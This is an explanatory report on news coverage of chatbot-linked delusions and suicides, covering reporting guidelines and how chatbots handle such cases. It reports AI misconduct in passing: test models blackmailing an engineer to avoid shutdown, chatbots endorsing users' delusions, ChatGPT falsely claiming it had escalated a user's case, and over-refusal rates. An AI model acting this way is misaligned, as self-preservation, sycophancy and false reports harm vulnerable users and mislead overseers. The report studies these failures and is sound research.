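| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
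| Documents on well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The experiment is good evidence that text about AI can influence how a model behaves, but the harmful effect was small. Documents on badly behaved AI increased bad choices by only 6 points, and did not increase them in other situations. Documents on well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to other situations. Removing text about AI also helped, but the filter removed neutral and favourable text too, so the improvement doesn't show how much harm the bad stories had done.

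These models are also far smaller than the chatbots people use, and choosing between two actions is much simpler than a long conversation. Some scenarios involved sycophancy, but the paper reports no test of delusions or of news coverage about them, and nobody else appears to have run one.

The amount of text also differs. If the press had published 10,000 articles on these cases, each about 1,500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), they would contain 15 million tokens. Tice and colleagues added 5.5 billion tokens of artificial documents to each model's training data, about 370 times as many. Commercial models train on much more text than those models did, so the articles would make up an even smaller share of their training data.

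### Stories about well-behaved AI

A small amount of text can have a large effect if a company uses it in a separate round of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in tests with fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The researchers took pretrained models and trained them further on invented stories about an AI that follows Anthropic's principles.

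Just 14 million tokens of these stories, slightly fewer than in the 10,000 hypothetical articles, significantly reduced bad behaviour in the tests. A larger set that also included documents about the principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations in which the AI character set boundaries and stayed calm. A chatbot would need the same skills with a user who was becoming delusional, although the researchers did not test this.

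Kutasov and colleagues think the earlier models misbehaved because of a gap in their safety training. That training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the tests required the models to act on their own with software tools. In this unfamiliar situation, the models seem to have relied on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining. Consistent with this, a model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

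Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes the problem mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." In the experiments, stories about AI behaving well reduced the bad behaviour, but this doesn't prove that stories about AI behaving badly caused it. Tice and colleagues tested this more directly by adding stories about AI behaving badly, and found a modest effect.

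### Whether later training overrides the coverage

Companies train their models extensively after pretraining, but this later training may not cancel what the models learned from news stories. Tice and colleagues tested part of this by giving all four models the same post-training, which did not remove the effect of pretraining on extra documents about well-behaved AI. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on those documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary web text.

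The effect of the bad documents did not last in the same way. After post-training, the model trained with them behaved better than the one trained only on ordinary text. The team suggests that examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. The damage did persist in some other versions of the experiment, which added the bad documents only towards the end of pretraining.

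News coverage of delusions could therefore make later chatbots safer. The stories describe the chatbot's behaviour as harmful, so they may help a model distinguish a validating reply from a good one, provided that post-training rewards the good one. However, they rarely show a chatbot handling the situation well, whereas the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues often showed an AI considering the bad action and then rejecting it.

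The DelusionEval results are also hard to reconcile with a strong harmful effect. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026 after months of heavy coverage, endorsed delusions in 1.2% of replies, compared with 36.7% for the much older GPT-4o. If the coverage had any harmful effect on GPT-5.4, other changes must have outweighed it. But OpenAI had been working to improve ChatGPT's replies to distressed users, and it isn't clear how much of the coverage was in GPT-5.4's training text, so the comparison can't show how the model would have behaved without the coverage.

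Later training seems most likely to fall short in long conversations. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions and behaved in related ways more often when the excerpts included more of the earlier conversation. If models fall back on pretraining in situations that their safety training doesn't cover well, any effect of the news stories should appear mostly in long conversations, which are also the kind the stories describe. This link is speculative, because a long conversation full of delusional messages could affect a model's replies regardless of what was in its training text.

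Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on real coverage of chatbot-linked delusions and another on the same amount of news about something else. After identical post-training, both copies would take the DelusionEval test with long conversation histories. Comparing how often they endorsed delusions would show whether the coverage had made the model more dangerous or safer. A third copy could train on versions of the same articles rewritten so that the chatbot doubts the user's idea and suggests talking to a friend or a doctor.

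## What news reports on chatbot harm should contain and leave out

Many journalists already follow voluntary guidelines from suicide-prevention groups on how to cover suicide, which are meant to protect readers. These guidelines are the natural starting point for chatbot stories, but they are worth adapting only if they change what newspapers print and, ideally, reduce deaths.

### The Vienna subway

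The best-known success of reporting guidelines comes from Vienna. Suicides and suicide attempts on the city's subway increased from 1984, and newspapers covered them dramatically. In mid-1987 a working group of the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention wrote guidelines and discussed them with the press. *Imitative suicide on the Viennese subway* (Sonneck, Etzersdorfer and Nagel-Kuess, 1994) reports that subway suicides fell by 75% in the second half of that year and stayed low for five years. The review *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads* counts 19 suicides and attempts in the first half of 1987 and three in the second.

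Chance alone is a poor explanation for the drop, since one this steep would happen only about four times in 10,000 if the risk had stayed the same all year. But the working group stepped in because the numbers were unusually high, and unusually high numbers tend to fall even without intervention. That might explain the lower numbers in autumn, but it less easily explains why they stayed low for five years.

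It is harder to tell whether the newspapers were responsible. Arendt, Markiewitz and Scherr, in *News for life*, criticise the Vienna research for not systematically analysing how the coverage changed. The railway review also notes that Sonneck and colleagues found no significant link between clusters of suicides and press reports, which counts against imitation. Vienna's overall suicide rate fell by 20% as well, according to the World Health Organization's *Preventing suicide* (2023), but a citywide rate depends on much more than coverage of subway suicides. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment elsewhere. The systematic review *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* includes no other test of reporting guidelines at a single site.

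Vienna is also hard to apply to chatbot stories, because the discussions there ended in an agreement not to report the suicides at all. It is therefore better evidence for not reporting than for careful wording. Not reporting would be hard to justify when the story concerns a product that hundreds of millions of people use and that its maker can change.

### Fifteen studies of guidelines

Scotti Requena and colleagues combined 15 studies from 11 countries and regions. Fourteen compared newspaper articles from before and after guidelines were released, and three compared suicides. The table gives some of the results for articles. Each ratio is the share of articles that followed a recommendation after the guidelines, divided by the share that followed it before. For example, if 45 of every 100 articles left out the suicide method before the guidelines, a ratio of 1.33 means that about 60 left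 it out afterwards.

| Recommendation | Ratio | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give accurate facts about suicide and prevention | 1.56 | 1.30 to 1.88 | 13 |
| Don't describe the method | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 | 12 |
| Don't reduce the death to a single cause | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 | 10 |
| Say where to find help | 3.48 | 0.92 to 13.10 | 8 |
| Report how people coped | 2.04 | 0.83 to 5.03 | 7 |
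| Don't use photographs, recordings or links | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.04 | 11 |
| Don't give the story top billing or repeat it unduly | 0.98 | 0.78 to 1.12 | 6 |
| Don't report details of a suicide note | 0.96 | 0.93 to 1.00 | 6 |

Newspapers clearly improved on facts and methods. The gain on single causes is less certain, because small studies with favourable results may have inflated it. The bottom three rows show no improvement, and these recommendations are the hardest to follow in chatbot stories. A ratio near 1 can also mean that most articles already complied, leaving little room for improvement.

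The guidelines' effect on suicides is unclear. The pooled suicide rate after the guidelines was 0.97 times the rate before, with a confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.11, so the true change could be anything from 16% fewer suicides to 11% more. But three studies were unlikely to detect an effect as small as the one we should expect. If guidelines completely prevented a 13% rise lasting four weeks after one celebrity's death each year, annual suicides would fall by only 1%.

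A deeper problem with before-and-after comparisons is that other things change too. In one South Korean study, eight and a half years separated the guidelines from the later articles. One of the Canadian studies counted suicides from 2019 to 2021, a period that includes the pandemic. The suicide studies adjusted for existing trends, and the Canadian ones also adjusted for unemployment, but no adjustment can cover every change in a country over several years. Health groups may also issue guidelines when people are already worried about the coverage, in which case some editors would have improved it anyway.

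Arendt and colleagues used a comparison group, which most of this research lacks. In 2019 they invited 63 German newsrooms to take online training in suicide reporting, and 22 took part. Across the 4,015 articles they analysed, the number that mentioned a method or location dropped by about half after each of two rounds of training. But they found no significant difference between the newsrooms that took part and those that declined, so the training may not have caused the drop.

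Arendt and colleagues did see fewer surges of harmful stories in the trained newsrooms. Those newsrooms had four days with a surge before the first round of training and four after it, while the other newsrooms had nine and then 15. The team calls this difference significant, but they used a test meant for paired observations, and these observations are not paired. In an ordinary comparison of the four numbers, the difference is well within the range of chance. The team also estimates that the regions with trained newsrooms had 17 fewer suicides over the following year than they would have had without the training, but they treat this figure very cautiously.

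### Working with journalists

Guidelines seem to work better when journalists help to write and promote them. Scotti Requena and colleagues report that suicides fell most in Austria, especially in regions where newspapers cooperated closely. In Australia, where media professionals helped develop the guidelines, reporting improved on recommendations that other countries struggled with. In parts of Canada, some journalists opposed the guidelines, and the results were weaker. The researchers couldn't test this pattern statistically because many studies don't record efforts to promote the guidelines. Some of the researchers also worked on the studies they are explaining.

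*Investigating the impact of parallel media engagement initiatives on suicide reporting* (Sinyor, Ekstein and colleagues, 2025) compared Canada, where journalists helped write the guidelines, with Israel, which spread its recommendations more passively. The paper's counts imply that the share of Canadian articles mentioning a suicide method fell from 40% in 2012 to 22% in 2016–2019, while the Israeli share hardly changed (63% and 66%). The share of articles giving simplistic explanations, however, fell from 80% to 58% in Israel and rose from 23% to 29% in Canada. The 2012 figures come from only 30 articles per country, and the Canadian papers were broadsheets while the Israeli ones were tabloids.

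The apparent benefits of cooperation may partly reflect which editors choose to cooperate, since an editor who welcomes training is probably careful already. Cooperation also takes continuing work. Mindframe (2025), the Australian programme, reports 207 contacts with media outlets in six months about articles that broke its guidelines.

### What the World Health Organization recommends

The World Health Organization makes 14 recommendations for reporting on suicide. It advises journalists to tell readers where to find help, give accurate facts about suicide and its prevention, and report how people have coped with suicidal thoughts. It also advises them to take particular care when covering celebrities' deaths and when interviewing people who are bereaved or have been suicidal, and to recognise that the work may affect journalists themselves.

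News reports should not make a suicide the top story, repeat the story more than necessary or attribute the death to a single cause. They should leave out the method, the place, the details of any note, and any photographs, recordings or links. They should also avoid sensational headlines and language that romanticises suicide, makes it seem normal or presents it as a solution.

Most of this applies to chatbot-linked deaths unchanged, but lawsuits and chat logs make some of the recommendations much harder to follow.

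### When a lawsuit names one cause

The World Health Organization warns that simple explanations of a suicide make vulnerable people with similar experiences more likely to identify with the person who died. Such explanations are also inaccurate, because several problems usually contribute to a suicide.

In *Reporting on Suicide* (2025), RTDNA, an American association of broadcast news directors, tells reporters to avoid "theories or information that depict a cause". A station that followed this strictly could hardly report a lawsuit over a chatbot-linked death, because the family has to argue that the product caused the death. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes the first American federal case of this kind, which a mother brought against the companion service Character.AI.

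Reporting a chatbot's alleged role in a suicide serves a strong public interest. If journalists answer every allegation by saying that suicide is complex, they help a company whose product did contribute. A chatbot can be one cause among several and still need fixing, and in many legal systems its maker can still be liable.

A workable compromise is to separate what the chatbot did from why the person died. Reporters can often establish from records whether the chatbot gave a crisis line or discouraged the user from telling his family. That the chatbot caused the death remains an allegation, and the article should say so near the top and include the company's reply.

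A news report should also mention other known difficulties in the person's life. These should come from the family or from documents, not only from the company's defence, because a list of a dead person's troubles can easily read as blame. If nothing else is known, the reporter can write that no court has ruled and that suicide rarely has one cause. *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026), from the British helpline charity Samaritans, similarly advises reporters covering inquests to be wary of repeating the "triggers" that witnesses suggest.

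### When the evidence is a chat log

The World Health Organization asks journalists not to publish suicide notes, final text messages or last social media posts. This applies even when the text is already public, because a news report reaches different people. A last conversation with a chatbot should be treated the same way.

Some of the evidence for the rule comes from ordinary people's deaths. The World Health Organization cites American research on clusters of youth suicides, in which newspapers had often covered the first death more prominently and in more detail, including the person's name or the existence of a note. The detail may not have caused the clusters, since editors may also give more space to a death that has already shaken a town. A chat log could plausibly do more harm than a note because it may show the chatbot approving of the plan or contain information about a method.

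But the chat log is often the main evidence of how the product behaved. Without it, readers have to trust a summary from the family's lawyer or the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, used Allan Brooks's full conversations to find facts about his case that the press had missed.

Journalists can resolve much of this by reading the full chat log but quoting very little of it. A newspaper could ask an independent clinician to read the whole log and count how often the chatbot responded in particular ways, as Moore and colleagues did for 19 people's conversations. A regulator learns more from a sentence such as "it suggested outside help in 12 of 40 conversations about suicide" than from the single worst message, which a lawyer may have picked from thousands. A short quotation is justified only if it shows a failure that a description can't. It should never include a method, a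 farewell or encouragement to die. Courts, regulators and researchers can still see the full text.

Lawyers could also help by not opening the announcement of a case with their client's last messages. In *Best Practices for Medico Legal Professionals Who Work with the Media*, the International Association for Suicide Prevention similarly advises officials who must disclose a suicide method not to mention it first, because journalists may then put it first too.

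### When litigation renews the story

A lawsuit can produce a filing, a reply, a hearing, a ruling and a settlement. If an article about each one retells the death, regular readers will read about it five times. The World Health Organization urges caution about repeating a story even when there is new information. Samaritans asks journalists not to link to earlier stories about suicide, or to illustrate a new death with pictures of people who died in earlier cases.

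These developments are still news. A newspaper that reports an accusation but not its dismissal leaves readers with a false impression. RTDNA accepts that less coverage isn't always safer, because it is harder for communities to deal with a problem they don't know about. Several deaths together may also reveal a pattern in a product that one death does not.

Several suicides among users of the same chatbot may be a coincidence, as Samaritans warns about deaths that share an age group or an area. The World Health Organization estimates that more than 700,000 people die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at the world's average rate, that would be roughly 70,000 deaths a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. This is a rough estimate because users differ from the world's population in age and country, but it means a list of users who died can't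 establish that the chatbot was dangerous.

A sensible approach is to tell the story of each death once. Later articles can open with the court case or the product and mention the death in a clause, without a portrait or a link to the original story. Minor procedural steps can wait for a round-up. A ruling or a major safety change may deserve the front page even though the death doesn't, and a dismissal should get as much space as the original claim. If there seems to be a pattern, reporters can give the number of cases and explain how they were counted, instead of printing a row of portraits.

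### Guidance written for chatbot stories

No press body or suicide-prevention group appears to have published formal rules for reporting chatbot-linked deaths or delusions. The charity Samaritans revised its media guidelines in June 2026 without mentioning chatbots, although it had raised "serious concerns" about their safety four months earlier in a policy briefing, *AI Chatbots* (2026).

The closest thing to guidelines for these reports is advice from the Association of Health Care Journalists, an American group, which held a webinar on the subject in September 2025 (AHCJ, *AI chatbots and mental health*, 2025). Two psychiatrists spoke alongside Rebecca Ruiz, a reporter at Mashable. In an interview with the association about her article on "AI psychosis", Ruiz said journalists should avoid stigmatising or sensationalising mental illness. Her article explained the label, listed warning signs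 and ways to get help, and told readers that experts don't believe AI by itself causes psychosis.

The association's glossary entry on "AI psychosis" is less careful. It describes a state that often includes hallucinations, though the King's College London researchers saw none in their 17 cases. Its list of symptoms includes "feeling stuck in a feedback loop", which could describe a worried user with no delusions. A reporter who copies the list may lead some healthy readers to diagnose themselves.

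The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *New data on suicide risks among ChatGPT users sparks online debate* recommends explaining both the benefits and the risks of using AI for mental health support. It also suggests pointing people to free or low-cost help, since cost is one reason they turn to chatbots.

### Rules for stories about delusions

Suicide guidelines don't cover stories in which someone became delusional and nobody died. The rules below are for those stories. "Direct evidence" means evidence from people with delusions or those close to them, however thin. "Analogy" means evidence from suicide or another behaviour, and "judgement" means the rule rests on reasoning alone.

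| Rule | Basis | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Describe how the belief grew, but leave out the persuasive text | Analogy | Deaths by a reported method rise most, and tic-like behaviours copied details from videos |
| Explain how the person recovered | Direct evidence, weak and mixed | One man recognised himself in another's story, but recovery stories brought no meaningful benefit in a trial of people with psychosis |
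| Name warning signs and sources of help | Direct evidence, anecdotal | A few users and friends have recognised a problem through coverage |
| Include a crisis line even if nobody died | Direct evidence, one case | Brooks had suicidal thoughts when his delusion collapsed |
| Give denominators | Judgement | A list of cases says nothing about how common they are |
| Avoid "epidemic" | Analogy and judgement | Suicide guidelines warn against the word, and nobody has measured incidence |

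One reason to leave out the persuasive text is that, according to the World Health Organization, readers of "myths versus facts" articles tend to recall the myths. An article that sets out a chatbot's best arguments for its own divinity and then quotes a psychiatrist who disagrees may therefore leave some readers remembering the arguments. But a reporter who removes too much makes it harder for readers to recognise themselves, as James did only after several paragraphs about Brooks. The details worth keeping are the ordinary ones, such as how the conversations began, how long they lasted, what the person stopped doing and whom they stopped seeing.

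An account of recovery should say what first made the person doubt the delusion, such as a sister's question or another chatbot's answer. The World Health Organization advises against making a survivor of a suicidal crisis seem heroic, since readers in trouble may feel they could never do the same. "Just log off" is poor advice on its own. Psychiatrists told TIME that people in a crisis should stop using the chatbot, but that ending the bond can feel like a breakup or a bereavement, which is another reason to print a crisis line.

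Warning signs, such as changes in sleep or mood and withdrawal from other people, are mainly for friends and relatives. 404 Media describes a man called David who had no name for what was happening to his friend until he heard the phrase "AI psychosis". His experience is a good reason for reports to use the label once, so that readers can search for it, and to explain that it isn't a diagnosis.

Reporters should give one estimate of how common the problem is, state exactly what it counts and admit that nobody knows the true rate, because the available numbers count different things. Ruiz mentions experts' worry that even if the problem affected, say, 1% of users, that would be a lot of people. With 800 million users, 1% is eight million. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week is less than a tenth of that, and it includes people who were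 already ill. The Vanderbilt study included only cases that staff had written down.

The Illinois Department of Public Health suggests that coverage of a murder-suicide cite facts showing that such events are rare, to reduce fear. Reporters can't yet say this as confidently about chatbot-linked delusions, but they can avoid exaggerating how common they are. In its *Ethical Reporting Guidelines for Media*, the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention warns against the words "epidemic" and "skyrocketing".

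A press organisation could adopt rules like these without writing a new code. Mindframe, for example, has separate recommendations for eating disorders within its general guidelines on mental illness.

### A news item, rewritten

Here is an invented news item that breaks most of these rules.

> **AI psychosis epidemic: chatbot drives dad of two insane**
>
> A chatbot drove a healthy father out of his mind in just three weeks, a bombshell lawsuit reveals. Daniel Marsh, 41, was an ordinary accountant until the chatbot told him he was "the first person to see what I really am". It gave him a secret mission to save it from its makers. He stopped sleeping, emptied his savings and ended up on a psychiatric ward. His case is the latest in a wave sweeping the country, and experts warn that anyone could be next.

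A more careful reporter might have written this.

> **Man sues chatbot maker over replies during mental health crisis**
>
> A 41-year-old man is suing the maker of a chatbot, alleging that its replies worsened a delusion that put him in hospital last spring. The company denies this, and no court has ruled on the claim. The man first used the chatbot for work, but over three weeks of long nightly conversations he came to believe, falsely, that it had chosen him to rescue it. A psychiatrist who read the full log for this newspaper found that the chatbot agreed with the belief in 64 of its 90 replies about it, and suggested talking to someone in three of them. The man had recently lost his job and was sleeping about three hours a night. He began to have doubts when his sister persuaded him to ask a different chatbot, which contradicted the first. He then saw a doctor, and he has since found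 work. Nobody knows how common such cases are. Researchers who searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at one American medical centre found 28 in which chatbot use had reportedly made psychosis worse, though doctors may have missed others. Warning signs include sleeping much less, avoiding friends and talking about a secret mission. A doctor can help, and anyone in crisis can call [local crisis line].

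The new headline drops "epidemic", which nobody has the data to support, and "insane", which could make readers ashamed to seek help. In the opening sentence, "alleging" replaces "reveals" because a complaint is one side's argument. "Worsened" replaces "drove", which would imply that the chatbot was the only cause.

The reporter cuts the words "healthy" and "ordinary" for the same reason and replaces them with the man's job loss and lack of sleep, if he agrees to disclose them. Because he is alive, the reporter can ask him. The reporter also leaves out his name, which adds nothing to the story and could let a future employer connect him to it.

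The quotation was the most memorable line in the careless version. A reader whose own chatbot had written something similar might have taken it as confirmation. The psychiatrist's count is better evidence of how the product behaved because it covers every reply about the belief, not just the strangest one.

The revised version replaces "a wave sweeping the country" with a number, and gives the number's source and main weakness. The careless version also ended with the man still on a psychiatric ward and a warning that anyone could be next, which didn't tell a frightened reader what to do. The revised version explains what raised the man's doubts and where to get help.

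The revision is more than twice as long and less dramatic, so fewer people might read it, and a warning protects only those who see it. However, the World Health Organization cites some evidence that people often share helpful material online more than sensational material. An editor who is short of space could cut the man's story to two sentences and keep the warning signs and the crisis line.

### Checking articles automatically

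Software could catch some of these problems before publication. *Applying language models for suicide prevention* (Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and Claude Opus, both now old models, on 40 Hebrew newspaper articles about suicide. The models and two psychology students scored each article against criteria based on the World Health Organization's guidelines. The two students' overall scores agreed at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's scores agreed with the students' at 0.81 and 0.87, and Claude Opus's at 0.73 and 0.78. Claude Opus tended to score the articles more harshly.

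That is good enough for an editor's first check, though checkers can agree on a total score and still disagree about which rules an article broke. The criteria would also need changing for chatbot stories. None of them covers suicide notes or final messages, so a checker could approve an article full of quotations from a chat log. They also make it a fault to suggest any link between the suicide and a life event, the person's social status or their mental state. A reporter who blamed only the chatbot would lose a point for giving a single reason, but one who also mentioned a job loss and a history of depression could lose two.

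## What chatbots should say about these cases

Rules for journalists have to suit all readers because a newspaper prints the same article for everyone. A chatbot answers one user at a time, so if it can tell who is in danger, it can be more careful with those users than a newspaper can be, and franker with the rest.

### What companies have published

OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) used a request for self-harm instructions as an example of one that could cause harm. It also promised ChatGPT users "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". OpenAI encourages businesses that build products on its models to keep that promise but doesn't require them to, so a companion app could run on the same model with looser rules.

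That month, OpenAI added that models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to mental distress. In December 2025, it published principles for users under 18, which call for extra care with self-harm, suicide and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

OpenAI revised the Spec twice more in 2026. On 18 August, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October, it reorganised the document around five values, introduced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

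The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October version with the previous one and found them similar in practice. OpenAI's most basic commitments, its "red-line principles," had not changed, including the promise about safety information. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what a model should do in difficult cases.

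Anthropic's rules for Claude are similar on suicide. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that Claude should respond with compassion to someone who mentions suicidal thoughts and point them to a helpline, a professional or someone they trust. According to the company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, the constitution published in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but sets firm rules for some high-stakes cases. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with the Spec's rules of action.

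Most of this guidance is about the user's own state of mind. OpenAI's notes on the two 2026 revisions, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, don't mention conversations about other people's deaths or delusions. General rules on honesty and self-harm still apply to those conversations, but applying them to, say, a question about a lawsuit takes interpretation. Models also may not follow the published rules, and OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec.

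### Rules that carry over from journalism

Chatbots, like newspapers, should leave out how a person died, because after a suicide is reported, deaths by the same method rise most. A user can keep asking, so the rule should cover the whole conversation, including requests to confirm a guess or rule out other methods.

Chatbots should also leave out the wording that drew someone into a delusion. If a user asks what the chatbot told the man in the news, they need only say that it agreed it was conscious and told him he had a special role. A chatbot that repeats the original messages, or acts them out, is addressing them to a new person, who can reply and continue the conversation.

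Chatbots should be as careful as news articles to say that the cause is uncertain. They should not present chatbot use as the only cause, or treat the person as bound to fall ill. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, argue that heavy chatbot use may worsen an illness that led to it. A judge may also have dismissed a court case after the model's training text ends, so the chatbot should search for the latest ruling or say how old its information is.

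The rule about recovery and sources of help needs adjusting for chatbots, because a chatbot may know something about the person asking. It can add a crisis line to any answer about a death. It can leave warning signs and accounts of recovery out of an answer about, for example, the date of the next court hearing, and include them for people who could use them.

### Rules that only chatbots need

Chatbots should answer factual questions about these cases but decline to give the method of a suicide. An agreement among editors not to cover a death, like the one in Vienna, can work only if nearly all of them keep to it. When one chatbot refuses to discuss a death that is already in the news, the user can read about it elsewhere in seconds, probably with more detail and no crisis line. Refusing also withholds information that might protect the user, such as how someone else got out of a delusion.

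Refusals may be most common where people particularly need an answer. When Moore and colleagues ran models on the real conversations in DelusionEval, the models refused in 5.4% of replies overall and 18.4% of replies to excerpts chosen for their metaphysical themes. Those users were discussing their own beliefs, so the rate for questions about the news could be quite different.

**Chatbots should not diagnose the user.** ChatGPT wrongly reassured the manic patient Shah and Morrin describe. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a similar case, in which a 26-year-old woman believed she could communicate with her dead brother and a chatbot reassured her that she wasn't crazy. Telling a healthy person that she seems to have "AI psychosis" would also be wrong, and could frighten her into watching herself for symptoms. A chatbot can say that it can't judge this from messages and explain what would be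 worth mentioning to a doctor.

**Chatbots should not play down lawsuits against their own makers.** The 2025 Spec listed protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among the company's goals. That is not an instruction to hide lawsuits, but a model trained with this goal in view might describe lawsuits against OpenAI more gently than lawsuits against a rival. To counter this, a chatbot can disclose that the defendant is its maker before giving both sides, as newspapers disclose their conflicts of interest.

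A sycophantic chatbot could also make the opposite mistake and agree with an angry user that its maker has killed people, or it could promise action it can't take. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Allan Brooks realised ChatGPT had misled him and wanted OpenAI to know, ChatGPT falsely told him that it was escalating the conversation for the company to review and that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag. A user in danger who believed this might wait for help that nobody is sending. The chatbot should explain how to make a complaint that a person will read.

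### One case and four people

In this invented case, a 34-year-old man died by suicide after months of long conversations with a chatbot he believed was conscious. His family is suing the company that made it, and four people ask that company's chatbot what happened to him. The chatbot's replies are also invented.

The replies draw on two short vignettes summarised in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*. In the unsafe one, a chatbot goes along with a user's delusions of grandeur and of reference (the belief that ordinary events carry personal messages). In the safe one, it acknowledges the user's distress without endorsing the belief, offers other explanations, suggests a way to calm down and encourages the user to seek human help.

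**The journalist** is writing about the lawsuit and wants the facts. A good reply might be:

> He died by suicide last spring. His family alleges that months of conversations with a chatbot contributed to his death. The company they are suing, which also makes the chatbot you're using now, denies the claim, and no court had ruled as of 20 November. The complaint quotes a few of his conversations, but the full log isn't public, so it's unclear how typical they are. He had also recently lost his job. I've left out how he died because reporting that can lead to further deaths. The complaint and the company's reply are in the public court file.

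Refusing because the subject is suicide would be a poor reply. So would beginning with the company's safeguards and the man's unemployment and mentioning the lawsuit only in the last sentence, even if every fact were true. The journalist may have a good reason to want the suicide method, but anyone can claim to be a journalist, and she can look it up in the court file.

**The worried parent** has a 16-year-old son who talks to the same chatbot most nights.

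> The man's family says he slept very little and stopped seeing them in the weeks before he died. I can't tell how your son is, and plenty of teenagers use chatbots a lot without becoming ill. Changes to look for include sleeping much less, dropping his friends, or talking about a secret mission. You could ask him what he likes to talk to it about, and listen before you argue. You can also ask him directly whether he has thought about suicide. If he has, or you think he isn't safe, call [local crisis line] now.

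A chatbot would reply poorly if it told her that her son shows signs of "AI psychosis", because that might start a quarrel and lead him to hide his chats. Telling her that nightly use is normal at his age could be worse, because she might stop looking for signs of trouble.

**The user who shows signs of suicidal thinking** wrote an hour earlier that he couldn't see a way forward.

> He died by suicide, and his family is suing the chatbot's maker. Earlier tonight you said you couldn't see a way forward. Are you thinking about suicide yourself? If you might act on it, call [local crisis line] now, or go to someone who can stay with you. People do come through nights like this one, and you can ask for help without explaining everything first.

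The journalist's reply with a crisis line added would be a poor answer here. It would follow most of the rules for newspapers, but it would give a man in danger a full account of someone like him who died, without addressing what he had written. The chatbot also shouldn't point out anything the two men have in common or direct him to the court file. Giving him only a phone number is also a poor answer, since he may take it as a sign that the conversation is over.

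A user who believes they have awakened a conscious AI wants to know whether the man who died had found the same thing. The user has mentioned sleeping about three hours a night.

> He did believe his chatbot was conscious. Other people have believed this too, and some later realised they were mistaken. I'm the same language model that everyone else uses, and nothing you've written has woken me up. Chatbots tend to agree with people and build on what they say, which can feel very convincing. Sleeping so little can also make things seem more significant than they are. It would be a good idea to stop for tonight and show some of these messages to someone you trust tomorrow. If you feel frightened or unsafe, you can call [local crisis line].

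The worst reply would follow the unsafe vignette and treat the dead man as an earlier discoverer. A less obvious failure is to give a disclaimer and then continue as before. Moore and colleagues found an example in the reasoning text of the model Qwen3.5, which included a reminder not to claim sentience in a scientific sense but concluded that, within the story, the model was alive through the user's love. A user who believes the story will hardly notice the distinction.

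The safe vignette includes alternative explanations "consistent with psychosis", which is hard to reconcile with the rule against diagnosis. The invented reply avoids this problem by mentioning lost sleep and agreeable software, which can affect anyone. Telling the user that they are psychotic might be correct, but a chatbot can't examine them, and they could easily switch to another chatbot that agrees with them.

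### Where the rules conflict

The four replies are written as if it were known who is asking. Suppose instead that this is unknown, and that 1,000 people ask about the death, ten of whom are at risk of suicide. A warning in every answer would reach all ten, but also 990 people who don't need it. Now suppose the chatbot warns only people flagged by a detector, which correctly flags eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others. About 58 people would get the warning, about 50 of whom are not at risk, and two people who are at risk would not get it.

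The best choice depends on what the warning contains. Mentioning a crisis line takes one sentence and does little harm to people who don't need it, so a chatbot can do so in every answer about a death. A list of symptoms could annoy healthy users or give them something new to worry about, much as health news does, so the chatbot should give one only when someone asks or shows signs of trouble. It should also see some sign of trouble before asking directly about suicide. Most of the people flagged in this example are not at risk, so the chatbot should ask them rather than assume they are.

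Guessing at someone's mental state is intrusive even when the guess is right. Carlbring and Andersson suggest in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that software should look for delusional language and switch the chatbot to a safer mode. A user may wonder why the tone has changed. Olisaeloka and colleagues want companies to tell people when and why a safeguard is active. This is fair to most users, but a man who already thinks he is being watched may be alarmed to learn that a detector has flagged him. The chatbot could instead refer to his own words ("you said you've hardly slept"), which is honest and easier to accept. The company could describe the detector in its public help pages.

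Memory makes these guesses more accurate and more intrusive. The October 2026 Spec has a new subsection on how a model should use conversations and memories to understand what users want, according to Newsroom America. A user's remark about suicide last night is clearly relevant to a question about someone's death, but a remark from two years ago may not be, and a user who has recovered could resent the reminder.

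Chatbots can follow these rules less reliably in long conversations, which also weakened some safe behaviours in DelusionEval. OpenAI explained in 2025 that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system drops part of it and gives priority to the newest and most relevant text. The dropped part could include a user's mention of suicide.

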